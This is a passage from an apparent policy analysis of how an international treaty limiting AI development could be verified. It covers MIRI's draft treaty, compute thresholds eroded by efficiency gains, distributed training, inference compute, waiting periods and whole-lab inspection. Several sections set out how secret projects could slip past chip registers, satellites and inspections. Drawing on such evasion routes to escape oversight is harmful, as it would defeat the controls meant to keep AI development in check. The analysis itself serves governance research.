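The table applies both central estimates to MIRI's main limit of 10^24 FLOP. It shows how much compute a developer would need today to match the best model that the limit would allow later.

| Years from now | If the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
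| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

After two years, developers could build models within the limit that would take 9 or 36 times that much compute today. The multiple would be 1 or 2,500 at the ends of Ho and colleagues' range.

MIRI set the limit below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. A developer could match that model within the limit after one year at the threefold rate, or after about seven months at the sixfold rate. Both periods have passed. Scher and colleagues expected that models trained at the limit would be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement took effect, and their draft lets the parties change the thresholds later.

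These projections assume that research continues at its recent pace. A treaty that ended large training runs might slow it.

### Anthropic's training figures

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

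A ban on training runs of 10^27 FLOP, which satellites can help enforce, would not have stopped most of these models. Neither would a ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP, and it is already doubtful whether that lower limit can be enforced. The training limits that are easiest to check from outside are now too high to affect many frontier models.

backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of them, known as Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the theory that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners assumed, more clusters are large enough. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

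Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods have since cut the compute needed to a third. Matching that model would then still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successor would take more. His numbers are guesses, but his reasoning is sound, since a limit that misses most new models can still cover the most dangerous ones. Nothing in Anthropic's statement suggests that any frontier model has used so little compute that it came close to MIRI's limit, which is a hundred times lower.

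### Ability from more inference

A developer can also get more out of a finished model by using more compute each time it runs. The model can reason longer, make several attempts, or work longer as an agent. This compute doesn't count toward a training limit unless the developer uses the output as training data.

Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). When nobody can check the answers, extra attempts help much less because the user doesn't know which answer to trust.

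Small clusters can do a lot of inference. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to generate a token. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year at 40% utilization, enough to generate a trillion tokens, or a million tokens for each of a million tasks. Actual output would be lower, since generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does.

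AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that standard tests of AI agents cap how much compute an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes both the agent's measured ability and how fast frontier AI appears to progress. A model could therefore pass a treaty's safety test on a small compute budget and still do something the treaty forbids on a larger one. Inspectors would have to test it with at least as much compute as a determined user could afford.

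Compute used at inference probably also accounts for part of the sixfold estimate. Ho and colleagues compared ability with training compute alone, but every model that advanced their frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which also spends extra compute when it answers. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.51 points higher than GPT-4o on their scale, almost a year of progress at the frontier, though their pretraining loss is nearly the same. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both contributed to that gain, and the scores don't separate their effects.

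### Training across many sites

Many checks assume that a large training run happens in one place, but companies no longer need to train that way. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, using its own network. Volunteers and startups have also trained models over the ordinary internet, on chips belonging to many owners.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs, but had been growing about twentyfold a year. A thousandth of a frontier run is between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, which is too far below a limit of 10^26 to reach it soon but close to MIRI's main limit. At that growth rate, the largest runs would have passed MIRI's limit during 2026.

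Spreading a run across several sites mostly weakens checks that depend on finding buildings. If a developer split a one-year run of 10^26 FLOP among ten sites, each would draw only about 1.1 MW, and its cooling equipment would look like a hotel's. Splitting the run affects a chip register much less, because ten sites with 800 chips each have as many chips as one site with 8,000. Coordinating distant sites also wastes some computing, so the developer would probably need more chips than at a single site.

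### Lowering the limit every year

The simplest remedy is to lower the compute limit as fast as efficiency improves. The table shows the limits, starting from 10^24 FLOP, that would hold the permitted ability at its present level. The numbers in brackets show how many H100s could reach each limit in a year at 40% utilization.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP (80) | 10^24 FLOP (80) |
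| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP (27) | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP (13) |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP (9) | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP (2) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP (3) | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP (less than 1) |

If the treaty fixes the schedule for lowering its limits in advance, inspectors need the same skills as before, but they have to find smaller and smaller quantities of chips. To keep pace, MIRI's cutoff for unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 1.8 or 0.4 within two years. At 0.4, even a single H100 would have to go into a monitored facility.

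A treaty that starts with a high limit has more room to lower it. Going from 10^27 to 10^26 would take about two years at the threefold rate and 15 months at the sixfold rate. After that, inspectors would be looking for sites close to the smallest that satellites can find, so starting high adds only a year or two of relatively easy verification.

Negotiators would also have to choose how fast to lower the compute limit. If they lowered it threefold a year while the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold, the permitted models would still improve as if their compute doubled every year. The right rate may have changed recently, since OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling much faster in 2026. But measures of overall ability have not sped up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers don't agree on why.

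The parties could instead adjust the schedule to measured progress, but then they would have to test models and agree on what the scores mean. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting sudden accelerations. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the rate had not changed. If a false alarm could force a country to shut down lawful projects, that country would contest every alarm.

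Political pressure is likely to push toward higher thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators will have to either handle many more models or raise their thresholds. A treaty that bans large training runs would have fewer such models to cover, but each cut to its compute threshold would bring more small developers under inspection.

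*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a threshold only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve closer examination. This makes an outdated threshold less dangerous, because exceeding it leads to further tests instead of an automatic ban. But the treaty would then depend on model-judgment obligations for its most important decisions, and a dangerous model below the threshold would never be tested.

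### Capping total capacity

A cap on all of a country's AI chips can still be checked by measurement alone. It covers inference, synthetic data and reinforcement learning without anyone having to tell them apart, and it applies whether the chips are in one building or a hundred. But it can't stop developers from using the permitted chips more efficiently.

If the world's total AI compute were capped at today's level, the leading developers could also roughly double their own by taking over capacity from other users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers' share was probably under half even with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included.

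Such a cap also would not prevent any particular training run. A country with 5 million H100-equivalents could perform about 6 × 10^28 FLOP a year at 40% utilization, enough for more than 600 runs of 10^26 FLOP. For the cap alone to prevent one such run, it would have to leave the whole country with fewer chips than a single commercial data center has.

The cap would still remove one source of progress by stopping growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI found that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it more than triples each year. To offset efficiency gains as well, states would have to retire chips. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the number of frontier AI chips in the world would have to fall from roughly 20 million to about 3.3 million after one year and 560,000 after two. Inspectors could easily count the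 scrapped chips, but it is hard to imagine governments agreeing to scrap them.

### Restricting research on efficiency

The remaining option is to slow the improvements themselves. MIRI's draft bans research that advances toward superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as better ways to train on scattered chips. If the ban worked, a given compute threshold would keep limiting what AI can do for much longer, so the parties wouldn't need to lower it as often.

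Measurement alone can't verify compliance with this remedy, since inspectors would depend mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and specialists who can read code. The remedy also conflicts with ordinary commercial work. A company that makes its chatbot cheaper to run has improved efficiency, and the same technique may make training cheaper. Publishing advances, as Plan A would, avoids the need to police them but also makes them available to secret projects.

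### Compute as an input to research

The strongest case for compute limits is that researchers need compute to find efficient methods. The compute used in a final training run doesn't include the failed experiments and smaller trials that came before it, so a Claude model trained with under 10^26 FLOP does not prove that a company with only that much compute could have developed it. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in ability, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. The paper argues for preserving the American lead in compute, so Anthropic has an interest in making this claim.

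*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up less because engineering is only part of the labor, and researchers also need compute for experiments. These are one writer's rough estimates of how much labor alone can do, and the speedups could grow if AI systems automate more of the research.

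Some improvements also work well only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A treaty that banned large runs would make such methods harder to discover and less useful. For models below MIRI's limit, the compute requirement might therefore fall much more slowly than sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this, so they calculated their figure by assuming that the gains are the same at every scale.

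Davidson asked whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, and concluded that scale-dependence would probably slow this only a little. He argues that companies likely measure their progress every few months, so their training runs don't grow enough between measurements to distort the result much. A treaty could cut the largest permitted run by a factor of a hundred or more, a much bigger change than the one he considered.

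There is also evidence against relying on compute limits to slow research. Barnett's analysis found that developers can work out many useful methods on a handful of chips. Compute limits also slow discovery more than copying. Once a method is public or stolen, a secret project can skip the experiments and needs only enough chips for the final training run. Compute limits would therefore work best early in a treaty, before better methods have spread, and alongside strong security at the leading companies.

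If compute drives research, a treaty could also limit how much compute goes to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job and reduce the share of compute spent on improving AI capabilities. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Companies have started to measure these shares. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* breaks down the company's compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

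Adding up the hours is simple, but someone has to decide which jobs count as capabilities research, so this is a workload-analysis obligation. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to withstand cheating, but estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but not to rule out a large secret run, because 6% of a year's computing at a site with 100,000 H100s is about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

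## Which obligations in current proposals could be checked now?

Most proposals for limiting AI combine duties that need very different checks. The most detailed is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Its 15 articles cover much more than its chip cutoff and training limits. Lighter proposals followed in 2026: a scheme for mutual warning of large training runs, a set of principles for American law, and a plan to put foreign auditors inside AI companies.

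### MIRI's draft, article by article

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using today's AI. The two countries would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that sets policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would collect declarations, coordinate inspections and adjust the technical limits, and either country could veto its decisions.

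The table sorts the duties into three classes. Its last column assumes that both governments admit inspectors. Duties labeled "visible conduct" fall outside the three classes because the other side sees directly whether a state has performed them.

| Duty, by article | Evidence | Class | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Do not develop superintelligence | Whether a system could destroy humanity | Model-judgment | No direct test; breaches of Article IV stand in for one |
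| II, III, XIV. Follow the definitions, governing bodies and amendment rules | Published decisions | Visible conduct | Now |
| IV. Stay under 10^24 FLOP in training and 10^23 in post-training | Chip counts; job records and re-runs at large sites | Measurement-only for the 10^24 limit at small sites, otherwise workload-analysis | Partly |
| IV. Report runs above 10^22 FLOP and wait for approval | Code, data, FLOP estimate | Workload-analysis | Now at monitored sites; small clusters can evade it |
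| IV. Use only approved techniques | Training code, re-runs | Workload-analysis | Now, with specialists on site |
| IV. Pause a run that shows worrying abilities | Tests of the unfinished model | Model-judgment | Tests can raise an alarm but cannot rule an ability out |
| V. Keep clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities and register them | Serial numbers, sales records, inspections | Measurement-only | Now for large clusters; up to two years for the smallest |
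| V. Give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and destroy them only under supervision | Transfer records, witnesses | Measurement-only | Now |
| VI. Track all new chips, and stop production where tracking fails | Factory counts, memory deliveries | Measurement-only | Now, with access to factories |
| VII. Use chips only for permitted work | Power and network readings, job records, re-runs | Workload-analysis | Resident inspectors can start now; secure on-chip methods need two to five years |
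| VII. Switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify | Power meters, seals | Measurement-only | Now |
| VIII. Do no banned research | Code, interviews, informants | Workload-analysis and model-judgment | Partly |
| IX. Let foreign interviewers and auditors meet researchers | Whether the meetings happen | Visible conduct | Now |
| X. Open suspected sites within 24 hours, and protect informants | Whether inspectors get in; informants' accounts | Visible conduct, though a state can hide retaliation | Now for access |
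| XI. Answer a complaint within five days | Date of the reply | Visible conduct | Now |
| XII. Use force only as a last resort and in proportion | Targets and stated reasons | Outside the classes | A political judgment |
| XIII. Submit permitted models for tests | The models and their results | Visible conduct, but the findings are model-judgment | Now, with the usual limits of testing |
| XV. Give a year's notice before leaving, and give up large clusters | Chip counts | Measurement-only | Now, if the departing state cooperates |

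Article I would be impossible to verify directly because the draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and nobody could safely test for that. Article II gets around the problem by presuming that any unauthorized AI development that breaks the limits in Article IV is an attempt to build superintelligence. The verifier then has to prove only that someone broke a limit. The presumption does not cover a dangerous system built within the limits, which is one reason Article VIII bans research on methods that would greatly increase what models can do. Specialists can read the code for a new method, but they would also have to estimate what models trained with it could do.

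The definition of a cluster also mixes classes. It covers chips that share a site, chips that work on the same jobs, and chips whose servers have links that can carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Inspectors can measure location and link speed, but they need workload analysis to tell whether distant chips share a job. Scher and colleagues chose the 25-gigabit threshold because internet connections outside data centers are slower. The threshold equals about 3.1 GB per second, and the small language models in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment needed only 2 to 3 GB per second. Two groups of chips could therefore train a small model together over a link below the threshold.

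Even the measurement-only duties can be hard to meet on time. Article V gives states 120 days to find every cluster above the cutoff. Under the timeline in an appendix to the same draft, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. Finding those between 16 and 100 could take up to two years. A state could therefore cooperate fully and still miss the deadline by more than a year, so a missed deadline would be poor evidence of cheating. Foreign verifiers would also have few tools for clusters of 100 chips or fewer. Scher and colleagues expect satellites and power monitoring to be no help at that size, and rely mainly on sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring and informants.

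### One training run under Article IV

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of medical text. This takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is legal but requires approval. Inspectors check three things:

- **Size.** Inspectors can check the company's FLOP estimate with simple arithmetic. They also need workload analysis to confirm that the company runs the job it submitted and doesn't extend it.
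- **Techniques.** Specialists compare the code with a list of approved methods. They may have to decide whether a modified version of an approved method is still the same method. The Technical Body can approve a set of small changes in advance.
- **Abilities.** The Technical Body can ask for unfinished versions of the model, test them, and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behavior.

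Testers would have little time for the ability tests. This run takes 42 hours on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization. A run at the 10^24 limit takes only seven hours on 100,000 H100s. If testers need several days, they will finish after training has ended, when the only remaining option is to forbid the use of the model. The Technical Body could gain time by limiting chip speed, which Article VII allows.

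The two governments do not have to agree on what the tests mean, because both countries' inspectors must approve the run, and a Chinese inspector who distrusts an American test can withhold approval. Similarly, Article VII keeps chips off if inspectors cannot verify their use. Under these rules, an immature verification method leads to lost computing instead of missed violations. The draft is therefore more workable than its duties to judge models suggest, but each country could obstruct the other's harmless projects.

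Inspections of suspected secret sites, by contrast, require consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the individual inspectors. These rules would matter mainly for the United States and China, whose distrust of each other is the main reason the draft exists.

### Two lighter proposals

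Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist and describe a gradual path toward it. In an early stage, the United States and China would tell each other in advance about major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) analyzes a stricter version of this idea. The United States and China could carry out training runs above a set amount of computing only if the runs were declared in advance and monitored. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A jointly run secretariat would compare reports based on these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep building more capable models without taking each other by surprise.

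Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for American legislation, not a treaty. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes details of several of these proposals. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

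| Duty | Evidence | Class | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daley: report chip inventories | Serial numbers, inspections | Measurement-only | Now for declared chips |
| Daley: declare large runs in advance and accept monitoring | Job records, re-runs, power readings | Workload-analysis | Partly; easier with a high threshold |
| Daley: grant access after a suspicious finding | Whether inspectors get in | Visible conduct | Now |
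| Amodei: assess risks before training or internal use | The filed report; tests of the model | Visible conduct, but whether the report is right is model-judgment | Now for filing |
| Amodei: submit models to outside testing | Test results | Model-judgment | Now, with the usual limits of testing |
| Amodei: admit evaluators with employee-like access | Whether they have the access | Visible conduct | Now |
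| Amodei: obey government orders to block a release or a training run | The order; job records | Workload-analysis, but the decision to block is model-judgment | Partly |
| Amodei: wait before using a stronger model to build the next | Dates, job records, model tests | Workload-analysis and model-judgment | Partly |

Daley's scheme contains no model-judgment duties because it sets no limit on ability. It requires less of governments than MIRI's draft, but its main duty is no easier to check, because finding an undeclared run takes the same evidence as finding a banned one. The parties could make detection easier by setting a high threshold, since few sites can complete a very large run. Daley also points out that a warning has to arrive in time to be useful. A site with 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so inspectors who reviewed its records once a month might learn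 about the run only after it ended.

Daley says that verification cannot create an interest in restraint. A country that is behind would welcome advance warning, but the leading country might refuse if it expected even a temporary lead to bring a lasting advantage.

### What a 14-day wait requires

Anthropic has begun to apply the waiting period to itself, but for 14 days instead of 60 to 90. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the shorter period to commercial pressure. Amodei said the company might lengthen it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use that model in research aimed at improving future models. Häggström finds this wholly inadequate because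 the waits would add up to only 12 weeks, even over six generations of models.

To check the 14-day period, an auditor would first have to establish when training ended. Developers often keep adjusting a model after pretraining, so a company could start the period early by declaring the model finished. The auditor would also need to test the model to decide whether it advances the frontier, and examine computing jobs to decide which aim at improving future models.

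Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that auditors must account for all of the company's computing, or it could run the new model on computers they haven't counted. They must also make sure that a version sold to customers isn't doing the research, with the results passed back to the company. Lifland concludes that nearly every plan to slow AI, short of shutting off the chips, needs audited records of how companies use their computing.

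A rule based on a model's age would require less judgment from auditors. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a rule under which companies may use only models that have reached a certain age for AI research. Auditors would compare dates and hashes and would not have to decide which models are significantly better. If the rule also forbade all other uses of a new model, auditors would not have to separate research from ordinary work, but the company would lose months of revenue from each model. The same post describes a "freeze", which bars models above a chosen ability level from AI research and so would again depend on testing models.

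The usefulness of this checking depends heavily on the length of the wait. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. These are median results from a highly uncertain model, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

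### Can inspectors replace missing technology?

Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centers, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Engineers have since tested many parts of a verification system, such as power classifiers and software for exact re-runs, but nobody has built a complete system and tested it against attacks.

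Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can replace much of the missing technology. Under MIRI's draft, which follows this approach, inspectors and cameras would watch declared sites until chips could report on themselves securely. The draft adopts Aarne and colleagues' estimate that this technology would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions available in months. Fitting it to existing chips might take another one or two years, so inspectors could rely on remote monitoring after three to seven years. That range includes the five years that Harack and colleagues expect. MIRI and Harack's group disagree mostly about whether states have to wait for the technology.

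AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that they do not. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The auditors could enter offices and data centers, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. The essay points out that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment, so they could show auditors their work mainly by sharing existing systems. Auditors could start with the jobs that use the most computing and ask what each is for. They could also enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work without supervision.

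The argument for using auditors is strong at sites that both governments know about. A specialist who can read the code, see the output and question the engineer can recognize a training run without a secure chip. Auditors could also check compliance with rules that hardware readings can't be used to check, such as a ban on certain kinds of training data.

The essay supports its case by noting that American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads by hand for more than two decades. But counting warheads only requires measurement, whereas an auditor reading work logs has to interpret what thousands of people and AI agents are doing. The essay suggests that auditors could direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the records for violations. The inspected company's agents are an unreliable source of evidence, and using outside agents still leaves open whose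 AI to trust.

Access to known companies also does little to expose a secret one. To find secret companies, AI Frontiers relies on production and sales records, satellite images and electricity data. These have all the weaknesses described earlier, and the main one is that the number of chips in existence when a treaty begins is uncertain. Whole-lab inspection therefore makes workload analysis possible sooner, but it does not improve the chip count, on which the rest of the verification depends.

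### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

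Daley uses the episode to show that no instrument could have produced either number. Suppose seismographs recorded 100 doubtful tremors in a year and ten of them were tests. Visiting three randomly chosen sites would give a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and visiting seven would give a 53% chance. A government would still have to decide whether 53% is enough, and each extra visit gives the inspectors another opportunity to spy.

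MIRI's draft allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites per country per year. On Parshall's figures for the United States, forty random visits over two years would have only about a 2% chance of finding any of the small clusters used for a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would do better than that because they would choose sites using tips and power records. Even so, inspections this limited could only follow up on good intelligence, not replace it.

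Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why governments resist more visits. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival complies, but that access may also reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. Restricting access to protect secrets leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty can cite to demand more access. Daley argues that AI makes this tradeoff harder to resolve, because better analysis of the same data finds more violations but also extracts more secrets.

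### What counts and meters give away

Counting and metering usually reveal less than workload analysis, but they are not harmless.

| Check | Class | What else the verifier could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Measurement-only | Where a rival's computing is, and which sites to attack or sabotage |
| Factory counts | Measurement-only | What share of chips work, a sign of how advanced the factory is |
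| Monthly energy total | Measurement-only | How busy a site is |
| Power reading every second | Workload-analysis | When a company trains models and when it serves customers |
| Audited job records | Workload-analysis | Staff, customers, unreleased models, and the code and data they use |
| Training code and data | Workload-analysis | The company's methods |

The power readings in the table could come from the same meter. A monthly total is enough to check an energy cap. A treaty could therefore protect some secrets by having a sealed meter store detailed readings and release only the totals, unless one looked suspicious.

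Job records reveal much more. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the entry for a research job lists its owner, the chips and time it used, and its code and datasets. For work that serves customers, the entry lists the customer's account and the model, and often includes the conversation. The public would see only totals and short descriptions of some projects, but auditors would see the underlying records. An American company might be willing to show these records to an American auditor but not to a Chinese one.

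AI Frontiers argues that foreign access would do little extra harm because AI companies already leak. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and governments can bribe staff or break into networks. The argument has some merit, but stealing part of a rival's work is slower and less certain than reading all of it with permission. The leading country would also lose more than its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that China would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone, and they accept that their own treaty would give up the American lead. Leaked methods could also help secret projects use fewer chips.

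Counting chips protects these training methods but reveals where a country's computing is. Coe and Vaynman are concerned about exposing weaknesses that matter in a war, and the location of computing is closer to that than a training recipe is. MIRI's draft openly treats this exposure as an advantage. It gathers chips into fewer sites partly so that other countries could disable them if the owner tried to build superintelligence, and Article XII permits military action as a last resort. A register of those sites, updated every 90 days, would give other countries the locations they need for an attack.

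The hardest cases are military and intelligence data centers. Article VII allows lighter monitoring of what they run, with more automation and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. But Article V requires each country to declare and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, including the ones in these data centers. If a government left them off the register, it could hide a secret AI project among them.
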